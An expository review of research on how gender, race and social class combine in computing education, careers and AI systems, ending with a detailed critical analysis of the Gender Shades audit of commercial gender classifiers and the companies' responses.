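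Interviews can bring out experiences that survey questions don't cover. For *The Intersectional Experiences of Black Women in Computing*, Rankin and Thomas (2020) interviewed 14 Black women: 10 who had recently started careers, three doctoral students and one professor. They recruited the women through snowball sampling, in which participants refer others to the researchers. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, compared their 152 initial themes, and merged them into 29 categories.

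Women who had studied at mainly white universities often described being the only Black woman in the room. One doctoral student had trained herself to ignore racist remarks so that she would not be constantly upset. Another woman had noticed in graduate school that studies of women in computing tended to leave out Black women. Graduates of historically Black colleges instead described approachable professors, and classmates who studied together and could admit when they didn't understand something. One of them later interned at a large company, where she was the only African American in her department. She said this did not fluster her because her college had prepared her for it.

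Four of the women had moved from a historically Black college to a mainly white university, and they found the university colder and more competitive. They could compare the two kinds of institution directly, but they had also moved from undergraduate to graduate study, which could account for some of the difference. One woman who had completed a joint program at two institutions said that some professors at the mainly white one seemed uncomfortable, but she did not know whether this was about her or they were like that with everyone.

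Rankin, Thomas and Erete (2021), in *Black Women Speak*, extended the approach to 24 Black women. They wrote to four women, each of whom recommended another, and kept recruiting in this way. They identified school classrooms, internships and mainly white universities as the three main settings where the women had been harmed. They call these "saturated sites of violence", using "violence" broadly to include damage to a person's confidence or career and the refusal to believe her account of the harm.

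Rankin and colleagues describe a woman they call Shannon, who went to a rural and mostly Black high school and took a "business computer class" that consisted of playing a simulation game about building wealth. She learned no programming, so she arrived at college without the preparation that introductory courses often assume. Rankin and colleagues interpret her story as racism and class inequality working together, which is plausible. Her story is weaker evidence about gender, since the boys at her school presumably had the same class to choose from.

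The researchers would object to sorting her experience in this way. Their participants found it almost impossible to tell where racism ended and sexism began, and the researchers treat that as a finding about how oppression works. But it also means the interviews cannot show whether Black women's experience differs from that of Black men or white women. A Black man could also be the only Black student in his class, and the warmth of historically Black colleges might matter just as much to him.

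Sampling limits the conclusions further. Women who recommend one another are likely to have things in common, and 17 of the 24 had a degree from a historically Black college. Nearly all were still studying or working in computing, so those who had left, and perhaps had the worst experiences, were missing. The researchers also searched the transcripts specifically for examples of oppression, which helps identify the forms it takes but is a poor way to learn how common it is. Yamaguchi and Burge surveyed a larger sample of 93 Black women in computing and held focus groups with them. This makes it easier to tell a shared experience from an isolated one, but they too had no comparison group.

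### Promotion and pay

There is less evidence about careers than about education, and sound figures by both race and gender on pay or on who quits technology jobs are hard to find. According to figures quoted by Fisk and colleagues, Black men hold 4.5% of computer and information systems manager jobs and Black women 2.3%, although the two groups are of similar size in the population. Citing a different source, they put Black women at 3% of computing professionals. If the two sources are comparable, Black women make up a somewhat smaller share of managers than of the profession as a whole, but that could reflect age, specialty or recent hiring as well as unequal promotion.

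WOCCC (2021), a research collaborative on women of color in computing, quotes a Black woman with a master's degree in computer science who watched white male colleagues rise past her at a large technology company. She wondered why they were "promoted with less qualifications than I". Her account is evidence that she saw the process as unfair. To find out whether it was, and whether the company treated Black women differently from white women or Black men, a researcher would need its personnel records. The researcher could then compare promotion rates for Black women, Black men, white women and white men who started at the same grade with similar qualifications and performance reviews.

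### Double jeopardy or invisibility?

Social psychology has two theories about how people fare when they belong to more than one disadvantaged group. In the first, double jeopardy, the disadvantages accumulate, so Black women should fare worse than both white women and Black men. In the second, intersectional invisibility, Black women are more likely to be overlooked than singled out, because people tend to picture a man when they think of Black people and a white woman when they think of women. Others forget a Black woman's contributions and do not hear what she says, but she may also escape some of the hostility directed at more typical members of each group.

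Double jeopardy fits the figures on managers and may fit the heavy borrowing by Black women at community colleges, but it does not hold in general. The gender gap in computer science degrees is narrower among Black graduates than among white ones. Rankin and colleagues also cite a study in which Black women were more interested in majoring in computer science than women of any other race, so a lack of interest does not seem to explain their low numbers.

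The idea that Black women are overlooked has more support. Rankin and colleagues cite earlier interviews that describe classmates who would not choose Black women as partners for group work, and Black graduate students who did not get the mentoring that white women received. Black women are also overlooked in the evaluations of programs for women, which count them among the participants but report only the average for the whole group.

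Black women are overlooked, but they also face hostility. Fisk and colleagues, who use the term "intersectional invisibility" themselves, also cite research in which teachers urged Black women toward easier subjects and other people stereotyped them as especially inept. They argue that white women at least benefit from a patronizing sexism that treats them as deserving protection, while Black women are stereotyped as angry and promiscuous. This evidence does not fit well with the invisibility account's prediction that Black women in computing face less hostility.

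A fairer test would be to ask all four groups the same questions, with separate questions about being ignored and being insulted. Double jeopardy predicts that Black women would report the most of both, whereas invisibility predicts that they would report being ignored more but insulted less. The interview studies included only Black women, so they don't allow this comparison.

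## Where does social class come in?

Rankin and colleagues could see the role of class in Shannon's story because she described the school she went to. Researchers can't see even that in most surveys and official counts of computing, which contain nothing about family background. *An examination of empirical evidence produced by a decade of K-12*, a review of research on computing in schools, found that fewer than 20% of studies reported socioeconomic status, the usual research term for some mix of income, education and occupation. Reviews of Brazilian research on women in computing have also found that it rarely covers class.

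Law and record-keeping partly explain why class is studied less than gender or race. The US Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex but does not mention class. Large American employers have long had to report the race and sex of their staff to the federal government, but not their parents' jobs or incomes. Class is also harder to ask about. Most people can easily state their gender and race, but a student may not know her parents' income. Class can also change within a lifetime. A programmer whose father drove a truck has a working-class background and a middle-class salary, so researchers have to decide which to measure. McCall sorted workers by their own education, whereas studies of students usually use their parents' background.

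Data on class also becomes scarcer as people get older. English schools record which pupils qualify for free meals, so researchers can count exam entries at 16 by family income. King's College London's *Student demographics*, an analysis of entries from 2013 to 2020, could not do this for A levels, the exams taken at 18, because the national database lacks free-meal data for those students.

### Measures of class

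Family income is the most direct measure, but it varies from year to year and leaves out savings and debts. Researchers who cannot get it often count people who receive aid instead. In American universities this usually means Pell Grants, federal aid for students from low-income families. Only citizens and eligible residents who apply can receive one, so the count misses poor students who never apply and nearly all foreign students. In England the equivalent is free school meals. Schools receive extra funding, called the pupil premium, for any child who has qualified for them in the past six years. Hobbs and Vignoles found that this measure would miss more than half of the poorest pupils.

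Parents' education is a better guide to what a family knows about university than to what it can afford. A first-generation student has no parent with a bachelor's degree. Parents' occupation gives some idea of a family's money and connections, and people tend to remember it. The UK's Social Mobility Commission recommends that employers ask what the main earner in the household did when the employee was about 14. Sorting thousands of job titles into classes then takes judgment.

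These measures often identify different people. A study that uses parents' education counts the daughter of a plumber with a thriving business as disadvantaged because she is a first-generation student, although she comes from a comfortable home. It leaves out the son of a single mother in graduate school, who may get a Pell Grant but whose mother already has a degree. A study that uses Pell Grants would count him and leave her out.

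In the Computing Research Association's 2025 survey, 59 departments reported that 26.3% of their bachelor's students had Pell Grants, and 74 reported that 20.4% were first-generation students. Different sets of departments answered the two questions, so the six-point difference may have little to do with the students. The survey compares its Pell figure with a national one of 31.6%, but this comparison may overstate how much better off computing students are. The national figure covers 5,423 institutions of every kind, while the survey covers mainly research universities. Foreign students, who are ineligible for Pell Grants, also make up about 12% of the survey's bachelor's enrollment. If departments included them in their totals, the Pell share among the other students would be about 30%.

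The larger problem is that the survey gives both figures only as totals. The same chapter breaks down graduates by gender and race, but it does not show how many of the Black women, for example, came from poor families. Readers can't work this out from the totals either. If about a quarter of students are women and about a quarter have Pell Grants, anywhere from none to nearly all of the women could have Pell Grants.

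A separate Computing Research Association survey of students at 158 institutions in late 2024 does divide first-generation students, those who are the first in their families to go to college, by gender. They made up 30.8% of 3,037 undergraduate women and 32.6% of 5,462 undergraduate men, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both figures are far above the 20.4% that departments reported. The two surveys cover different institutions, and first-generation students may have been more willing than others to answer the student survey. Departments also rely on university records, which may define "first-generation" differently.

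Broad racial categories can also hide class differences. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025), a study of introductory physics, divided Asian students into 19 groups. Only 6.2% of the Japanese students were first-generation, compared with over 80% of those who were both Asian and Hispanic. The researchers also wanted to analyze gender and first-generation status, but their sample was too small. If computing students vary as much, the high number of Asian graduates is weak evidence about the chances of Asian students from poorer families.

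### Girls, boys and poverty in English schools

English exam records cover enough pupils to analyse gender, ethnicity and class together. Kemp, Wong and Berry (2019), in *Female performance and participation in computer science*, used them to study everyone who took GCSEs (the exams for 16-year-olds) in 2016. Of 583,547 pupils, 60,736 took computer science, of whom only 12,388 were girls. The table gives the share of pupils who took computer science in schools that offered it. The figures in the last row come from adding up the groups.

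| | Girls, no pupil premium | Girls, pupil premium | Boys, no pupil premium | Boys, pupil premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5.6% | 5.4% | 24.9% | 20.1% |
| Black | 8.8% | 6.4% | 18.9% | 16.1% |
| Asian | 12.0% | 9.4% | 28.4% | 23.3% |
| Chinese | 15.7% | 18.9% | 41.4% | 42.9% |
| All, including smaller groups | 6.4% | 6.0% | 25.1% | 20.1% |

Poverty made much more difference to boys than to girls. Boys on the pupil premium were 5 percentage points less likely to take computer science than other boys, while the gap among girls was under half a point. If the gender and class gaps added together, 1.4% of poorer girls would have taken the subject, and if they multiplied, 5.1% would have. In fact, 6.0% did. Poorer boys were still more than three times as likely as poorer girls to take it.

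The pattern also varies by ethnicity. Black girls on the pupil premium took computer science slightly more often than white girls who were not on it. Among Black and Asian girls, the class gap was more than two points, but this does not show in the total for all girls because most of them are white. Chinese pupils are an exception, as the poorer group had higher figures, but only 18 girls in that group took the subject.

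Kemp and colleagues' second measure was an index of child poverty in the area where each pupil lived, and for girls it gave the opposite result. In the poorest tenth of areas 7.2% of girls took computer science, compared with 5.0% in the richest tenth. Among boys the figures were 21.1% and 24.8%, which agrees with the first measure. Because the index describes neighborhoods rather than households, it counts a doctor's daughter on a poor street as poor. But it also includes families who have little money and don't qualify for free meals.

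When the researchers divided the girls by ethnicity, they found that white girls and girls of mixed ethnicity were more likely to take the subject if they lived in the poorest areas than in the richest, while Asian, Black and Chinese girls were less likely to. On the other measure of poverty, however, poorer white girls were slightly less likely to take it. Neither result explains much about individual choices, since the neighborhood index accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation among girls. Kemp and colleagues suggest that working-class families may see computer science as a route to a good income, but they had no data on why girls chose it.

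Later figures from King's College London support the pupil premium result. Throughout the period to 2020, girls who had received free school meals took computer science less often than other girls, and the same was true of boys. In 2019, 11.3% of all pupils who had received free school meals took the subject, compared with 14.6% of other pupils.

The class gap also depends on the subject. Until 2017 pupils could instead take a GCSE in information and communication technology, which covered spreadsheets, databases and desktop publishing. It had almost no class gap, as about 26% of both the girls and the boys who took it were on the pupil premium, close to the share among all pupils. Among white girls on the pupil premium, 19.3% took it where their school offered it, compared with 5.4% for computer science. The government then withdrew it, leaving computer science as the only GCSE in computing.

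The table leaves out pupils whose schools did not offer computer science, about a third of the total. If poorer pupils attend such schools more often, the full class gap is wider than the table shows. *Quantifying Disparities in Computing Education* (2021), a study of 1,537,073 high school students in Texas, separates access to a course from participation in it, and measures inequality with an index that accounts for combined groups. Kim's 2025 study of computer science enrollment in North Carolina, described in the Duke Center for Child and Family Policy's *Summary*, used 14 years of school records.

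### Class in the introductory course

For students who choose computing, the effect of the first course may depend on both gender and class. In *Examining the relationship between introductory computing course experiences, self-efficacy, and belonging*, Blaney and Stout (2017) compared students by gender and by whether a parent had been to college. They examined how students' experiences in the course were related to their self-efficacy (the belief that they can succeed) and their sense of belonging in computing. For some experiences, the relationship was strongest among first-generation women.

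If the course caused the difference in confidence, its quality would affect first-generation women most, for better or worse. A woman with no graduate in her family may well have little else to judge herself by. But cause and effect could also run the other way, because a student who already feels at home in computing may remember the same course more kindly. A strong connection between course and confidence among these women also does not mean that they had the lowest confidence.

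Bartsch, Murphy and Edmison, in *Like Navigating A Dark Labyrinth*, found that first-generation and low-income students had lower self-efficacy and felt underprepared. They surveyed only 43 people at two colleges, too few to analyze low-income women and men separately.

Parker, Solomon and colleagues (2018), in *Socioeconomic Status and Computer Science Achievement*, looked at how class might affect what students learn. They expected richer students to do better because they had more access to computing, through school courses, home computers and people who encouraged them. The other possible explanation they considered was spatial ability, which includes picturing how an object would look after being turned. The participants were 163 students at two public universities in the southeastern United States, most of them in a course for people who did not plan to study computing. Near the end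 of the course, they answered questions about family affluence, took a spatial test, answered questions about their access to computing and then took a 12-question programming test.

The researchers compared three structural equation models, which are sets of linked regressions. The best of them can be written as two equations, with every variable measured in standard deviations:

spatial ability = 0.405 × affluence

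programming score = 0.957 × spatial ability

Multiplying the two coefficients gives 0.39, so a student whose family was one standard deviation richer would be expected to score about 0.39 standard deviations higher through spatial ability alone. In the model that used access instead, none of the access measures was connected with the programming score.

These numbers are too unreliable to use, because none of the models fits the data. On one common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and the researchers wanted at least 0.95, the best model scored 0.009. In the model that included both access and spatial ability, the second coefficient was −1.00 rather than 0.957, which would mean that better spatial ability lowers programming scores. Parker and colleagues acknowledge the poor fit and call their work exploratory. Their sample was also unusually affluent, since most of the students attended a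 university where the median family income was $130,000.

An experiment they cite provides better evidence. Cooper and colleagues ran a ten-day computing workshop. On eight of the days, some students spent 45 minutes on spatial exercises while the others reviewed the computing material. The first group did better on the computing test despite spending less time on computing. Its poorer students did as well as its richer ones, while the class gap remained in the other group. The researchers decided to compare students by class only afterwards, so the result needs repeating.

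Parker and colleagues did not analyze class together with gender or race, although 71% of their participants were women. *Socioeconomic Status Modifies the Sex Difference in Spatial Skill*, a study of children in second and third grade, suggests that doing so would matter. Boys from middle- and high-income families outscored girls from similar families on two spatial tasks, but boys and girls from low-income families did equally well. Averages for all boys and all girls would have suggested an advantage that boys from low-income families did not have.

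### What poor Black women expected from computing

In 2001 Lynette Kvasny interviewed African American women taking a 14-week computer course in Atlanta. *Triple Jeopardy* (Kvasny, 2003) describes how they talked about technology as a way for whole groups of women to rise economically and socially. In *Minority Women See Advancement Through Information Technology*, Roach's news report on the study, Kvasny says the women compared cyberspace to the promised land of Exodus. Kvasny herself thought computer skills could also help such women outside work, for example to get a neighborhood bus stop, take a bad landlord to court or file for child support.

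Kvasny contrasted the optimism of the women in the course with earlier studies in which professional women saw few chances of advancement in a field dominated by white men. Class could explain the difference, since a woman with no office job may gain more from basic skills than a programmer would from another certificate. But most of the professional women in those studies were white, so the two groups differed in race as well as class. Interviews with middle-class Black women would have made it easier to tell which mattered. Kvasny also doubted that the course would deliver what its students hoped for. She expected them to find work in the service sector, not as programmers or systems analysts.

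Kvasny, Trauth and Morgan (2009), in *Power relations in IT education and work*, brought together research on Black women who worked in information technology or were learning it. They objected to the habit of treating women in the field as a homogeneous group, and gave race and class the same weight as gender. Their evidence concerns how Black women experienced and responded to exclusion, but it does not measure how much class adds to the effects of gender or race.

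### Class and gender in British government computing

The clearest account of how gender and class worked together in computing is Mar Hicks's *Programmed Inequality* (2017), which uses government archives to trace the history of computing in the British civil service from the Second World War to the 1970s. The service divided its staff into formal classes, with administrators at the top, followed by executive staff, clerical staff, and those who ran office machines. Women did most of the machine work, including operating and programming early computers, and officials considered it routine.

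In 1955 the civil service introduced equal pay for women and men in the same job, but it left out the machine grades. So few men worked in those grades that there was no male wage for the women to match.

By the 1960s senior officials saw computers as tools of management and wanted people of management rank to run them. In practice this meant young men from the executive class, many with no technical training. Hicks describes a woman who in 1959 programmed and tested computers while training two new male recruits. They went on to management posts, and she became their assistant. Her gender counted against her, and so did her grade, because the service did not expect machine operators to rise into management.

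Many of the recruits did not want to stay in computing, and the government ran short of skilled staff. Hicks argues that this shortage led it to favor a few very large computers that a small staff could control, and to push British manufacturers to build them just as the market was moving toward smaller machines. Other things also hurt the British computer industry, above all American competition, so it is hard to say how much of its decline came from these staffing decisions. The evidence about how officials chose staff is stronger, because they wrote down whom they wanted and why.

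### Caste and gender in India

Many Indian families regard computing as a suitable career for a daughter, and the field there does not have the strongly masculine image it has in the United States. But Upadhya's *Employment, Exclusion and "Merit" in the Indian IT Industry* (2007) found that the industry's workforce came mainly from urban, middle-class and upper-caste families. A company could therefore hire many women and still hire few from poor or lower-caste families.

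Caste overlaps heavily with class, but people inherit it and keep it even if they become rich. India's public colleges reserve places for disadvantaged castes and so record who holds them, but private employers have no such quotas and seldom publish figures on caste. Vaghela, Jackson and Sengers (2022), in *Interrupting Merit, Subverting Legibility*, studied Dalit engineers, whose communities upper castes once treated as untouchable. Many of their colleagues believed that caste no longer mattered in computing, which made it risky to mention. Engineers who hide their caste to avoid prejudice are also missing from any count that relies on self-reporting.

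### Class in AI systems

Tests of AI systems also need a stand-in for class, which in American medicine is often health insurance. *Underdiagnosis Bias of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms Applied to Chest Radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari et al., 2021) used about 700,000 chest X-rays from three public collections to train software to detect disease, then counted how often the software reported "no finding" for patients whose radiologist had found something. This error is dangerous because a hospital that used the software to decide whom to see first would send those patients to the back of the line.

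The software missed disease more often in women, in Black and Hispanic patients and in people under 20. One of the collections also recorded insurance, and in that collection the software missed disease more often in patients on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. Miss rates were often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

The Medicaid result is hard to interpret as an effect of class. One comparison group was patients on Medicare, most of whom are over 65, and the software missed disease less often in older people. Some of the gap between the two programs could therefore be due to age. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected more broadly that biases in the test data, such as errors in the recorded diagnoses, could produce such differences even if the software worked equally well for everyone.

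Yang and colleagues (2025) tested newer models, trained on X-rays and their written reports, against radiologists' readings. The models missed disease more often in disadvantaged groups, especially in Black women. This extends the earlier findings on race and sex, but not the one on insurance.

*Extracting Intersectional Stereotypes from Embeddings* (Charlesworth et al., 2024) included class directly. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in billions of words of text, so words used in similar ways get similar numbers. The researchers measured whether each of a large set of adjectives was closer to words for men or women, for white or Black people, and for rich or poor people, and used the results to assign it to a combined group. White men received 59% of the adjectives and Black women 5%. Groups that included "rich" received more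 adjectives than other groups, and those adjectives were more positive and suggested more warmth and competence.

The researchers checked their method on occupations, where the associations broadly agreed with the makeup of the workforce. But because the method places a word on each scale separately and then combines the results, it would miss a stereotype that applies to poor Black women but not to poor people, Black people or women in general. It also depends on words such as "rich" and "poor", although people often convey class indirectly, through a job, a neighborhood or a first name. This also complicates tests of race that rely on names, because if a typically Black name also suggests a poor family, a system's response to it may be partly a response to class.

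## What did Gender Shades test, and what did it show?

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known intersectional test of an AI system. It measured how often three commercial gender classifiers, which label a face as male or female, mislabeled people with lighter and darker skin. It did not test face recognition, which decides whether two images show the same person or searches a database for someone, and it did not record anyone's race. People often report the study as if it had done both, as The New York Times did in its headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy".

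According to MIT News, the idea for Gender Shades came from an earlier project, in which a team led by Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, built a device that followed its user's movements with a commercial face-analysis program. The program was so unreliable on darker-skinned people that a lighter-skinned colleague had to present the device in public. Buolamwini, who is Black, then submitted photographs of herself to several commercial programs. Some found no face, and the rest got her gender wrong. To learn whether this was a general pattern, she and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, needed a large set of faces with known gender and skin type.

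### The faces and their labels

Existing test collections contained too few darker-skinned women. IJB-A, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2015 as a geographically diverse set, covered 500 public figures. Buolamwini and Gebru labeled them by skin type and found that 59.4% were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4%, or 22 people, were darker-skinned women. On such a set, a gender classifier could mislabel a third of the darker-skinned women and still score 98.5% if it made no other mistakes. Adience, a larger collection made for testing gender classifiers, was 86.2% lighter-skinned. NIST had also tested nine gender classifiers and found that all did worse on women, but it used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

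The researchers therefore built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose countries where women held a large share of the seats and most people had either very dark or very light skin: Rwanda (75 members), Senegal (149), South Africa (437), Iceland (63), Finland (197) and Sweden (349).

Gender Shades sorted politicians by skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries, and because people whom Americans call Black have a wide range of skin colors. Default camera settings also tend to expose lighter skin better, so skin color could affect the software directly. A dermatologist assigned each face's final label on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk and which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV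 to VI as darker. Three people, including the two researchers, labeled gender from each politician's name, title and appearance. Combining skin type and gender produced four groups: 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men.

In April and May 2017, Gender Shades ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. It included Face++ because earlier studies had found that face recognition software from Asia did better on Asian faces and Western software did better on Western ones. The benchmark included no Asian parliament, so the audit could not properly test this, but it could show whether a Chinese product had the same weaknesses as the American ones.

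### Error rates for the four groups

| Share mislabeled | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| All women | 10.7% | 20.3% | 21.3% |
| All men | 2.6% | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 22.4% | 16.5% |
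| All lighter-skinned people | 0.7% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% |

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the benchmark but accounted for 61% to 72% of each product's errors.

A company that looked only at the bottom row could have advertised an accuracy of 88% to 94%. An audit by gender alone would have been more worrying but still misleading. Microsoft's average error rate of 10.7% for women is far higher than its rate for lighter-skinned women and about half its rate for darker-skinned women. The averages would have been even more misleading on IJB-A, an older test set with a different mix of people. If the error rate in each group had stayed the same, Microsoft's error rate on that set would have been about 5% for all women and 2% for everyone.

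Gender Shades defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which is the share of wrong answers among faces given a particular label. But its numbers only make sense as the share of each group that the product mislabeled. If Microsoft mislabeled 10.7% of the women and 2.6% of the men, then 96.5% of the faces it labeled female belonged to women. That 96.5% is the positive predictive value, but the paper lists it as the true positive rate, so it appears to have swapped the two rows. Face++'s averages are also slightly off, since its error rates for the two groups of women imply 19.6% for all women rather than the reported 21.3%. Neither problem affects the comparison between the four groups.

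### Adding and multiplying

Darker-skinned women would have had high error rates even if the effects of gender and skin type had simply added up. With lighter-skinned men as the baseline, the additive expectations for darker-skinned women are:

Microsoft: 0.0 + (1.7 − 0.0) + (6.0 − 0.0) = 7.7%

IBM: 0.3 + (7.1 − 0.3) + (12.0 − 0.3) = 18.8%

Face++: 0.8 + (6.0 − 0.8) + (0.7 − 0.8) = 5.9%

The actual error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.7% for IBM and 34.5% for Face++. These were 13, 16 and 29 percentage points higher than a forecast based on the other three groups, and this difference is the interaction. It makes up more than half of Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women and most of Face++'s.

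Multiplying gives a different answer for IBM. Its error rate for lighter-skinned women was about 24 times the rate for lighter-skinned men, and its rate for darker-skinned men was 40 times as high. The multiplicative expectation for darker-skinned women is therefore

0.3% × (7.1 ÷ 0.3) × (12.0 ÷ 0.3) = 284%

which is impossible. The actual 34.7% is far below it, so on this scale IBM's product did better on darker-skinned women than expected. Some researchers avoid impossible percentages by multiplying odds, the number of errors for each correct answer. That gives an expectation of about 78%, still more than twice the actual rate.

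Both scales lead to the same conclusion about Face++, whose multiplicative expectation is 5.3%. No multiplicative expectation can be calculated for Microsoft, because it mislabeled no lighter-skinned men and its baseline error rate is therefore zero.

The multiplicative result for IBM depends on very few people. Its 0.3% error rate for lighter-skinned men represents one error among 385 men. If IBM's software had mislabeled ten of them, the expected error rate for darker-skinned women would have fallen to about 33%, just below the actual rate, and the interaction would have changed direction. The additive figure would have moved by only two or three percentage points. The additive scale is also more useful for working out how many extra people the software mislabels.

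### Why Face++ did so well on darker-skinned men

Face++ had the lowest error rate of the three products on darker-skinned men and almost the highest on darker-skinned women. Both results reflect a tendency to label darker-skinned people male. A gender classifier usually computes a score for how male a face looks and labels the face male if the score passes a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff makes it classify more men correctly and more women incorrectly. A program that labeled every darker-skinned person male would have an error rate of 0% for the men and 100% for the women.

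All three products labeled too many darker-skinned people male. Men were 54% of the darker-skinned people in the benchmark, but the error rates imply that Face++ labeled about 69% of that group male, IBM about 63% and Microsoft about 60%. A test that included only men would have made Face++ look like the fairest product.

Customers of Microsoft and Face++ could not correct this by changing the cutoff, because those products returned a label without a score. A different cutoff would probably have helped little with IBM's product. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) studied a later version that returned scores. That version rated almost every darker-skinned woman as very clearly female or very clearly male, so few of the errors had scores near the cutoff.

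### The South African portraits

Nearly all the darker-skinned people in the benchmark were African, and most of the lighter-skinned ones were European. The European portraits generally had higher resolution and less variation in pose, so the software's results might have reflected differences in the photographs rather than in skin color. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed the South African portraits separately. These were consistent in pose and lighting, and their resolution was comparable to that of the European ones. They showed 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned people.

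| Share mislabeled, South Africa only | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 23.8% | 33.1% | 36.0% |
| Darker-skinned men | 0.0% | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

The error rates for darker-skinned women hardly changed, and Microsoft's product misclassified only these women. Poor photographs from some parliaments therefore cannot be the main explanation. The zero error rates for lighter-skinned women are weaker evidence, because there were only about 27 of them. A product with a true error rate of 10% would classify all 27 correctly about one time in 17. The check also does not show whether skin color itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru thought that darker skin might go along with face shapes or gender presentations that were rare in the companies' training data.

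### The second audit

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, two months before the study came out. IBM released a new version after 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about 190. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested all three again in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a smaller American company.

| Darker-skinned women mislabeled | May 2017 | August 2018 |
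|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Amazon and Kairos mislabeled no lighter-skinned men. Amazon's overall error rate was 8.7%, lower than IBM's or Face++'s in 2017, but its rate for darker-skinned women was about as high as theirs had been. VentureBeat reported that Amazon mislabeled 19% of all women, which implies a rate of 7% or 8% for lighter-skinned women.

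Raji and Buolamwini conclude that publicly naming companies pushes them to improve. This is supported by the fact that Microsoft and IBM both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker support because nobody had tested their products on these faces in 2017, so they might have improved too. The named companies could also have tuned their products to this kind of portrait. They did not have the benchmark, but *Gender Shades* described it well enough for them to rebuild it.

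Which answers a test counts can greatly affect the error rate it reports. On its own copy of the benchmark, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, a fifth of what the second audit found, but it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon responded the day after the results appeared. Matt Wood, an executive at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, called the research misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Rekognition, the product tested, offers both face recognition and facial analysis, which includes gender classification. Wood wrote that the two use different technology and training data, so a test of one cannot measure the accuracy of the other. *Note to Press* (2019), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, made the same complaint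 about the news coverage.

The objection that the audit had not tested face recognition itself was correct, and Raji and Buolamwini had invited it by writing that they wanted to "expose performance vulnerabilities in commercial facial recognition products". But the error rates were correct for the task they had tested, and Amazon was also selling software for that task. A later open letter from AI researchers, which DevClass covered, argued that the audit was meant to show the need for intersectional testing of such products. Finding out whether face recognition has similar problems requires testing it directly.

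Wood's second objection was that the researchers had not stated a confidence threshold, and that Amazon recommended 99% for police work. That recommendation was for face recognition, so it helps little in judging gender labels. Discarding uncertain answers would lower any product's error rate, as it did for IBM. But in the first audit, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, so a strict threshold would leave more darker-skinned women without an answer. An error rate that excludes them would make the software look fairer than it is. Customers may not use a threshold anyway. The Washington County sheriff's office, which used Rekognition, said it did not set one, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*.

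Wood also said that the researchers had used an outdated version, and that Amazon had since run its own test on more than 12,000 images. It covered 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnicities. Buolamwini replied that some customers keep using old versions, and that nobody could judge Amazon's test without knowing more about the images. The test included 1,000 African American women, nearly four times the number of darker-skinned women in the parliamentary benchmark. Wood's post gave no error rate for them, although Amazon had the data to calculate one. He compared accuracy along a single axis, ethnicity, but the dispute was about darker-skinned women, a group defined by both skin type and gender.

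### Companies that stopped selling it

IBM left the face-analysis market in 2020. Two years later, Microsoft announced that it would stop offering software that predicts a person's gender, age or emotional state. Hill (2022) wrote in the New York Times article *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* that activists and academics had for years called such tools biased, unreliable or invasive. New customers lost access within days. Existing customers could keep using the gender labels until June 30, 2023, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition*.

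Microsoft had the best results of the five companies in 2018, with an error rate of 1.5% for darker-skinned women, but it still withdrew its gender classification feature. The objection that software should not guess people's gender from their faces applies however accurate the software is.

Other companies continued to offer gender classification. Krishnan (2025), in *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification*, lists Amazon, DeepVision AI and FaceX among firms that have built it into commercial software. The list relies on product pages from 2022 and still includes Microsoft, so it is a poor guide to what is on sale now.

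### Skin tone, hair and makeup

Muthukumar and colleagues, a team at IBM, had hoped to close the gap by building a classifier that did not depend on skin type. They first checked whether skin tone caused the existing classifier's errors. In their own close copy of the benchmark, which had 1,204 politicians, they changed the brightness of each person's skin and left the rest of the face unchanged. They then ran the original and altered pictures through IBM's product, which at the time labeled 82.5% of darker-skinned women correctly and at least 98.5% of every other group.

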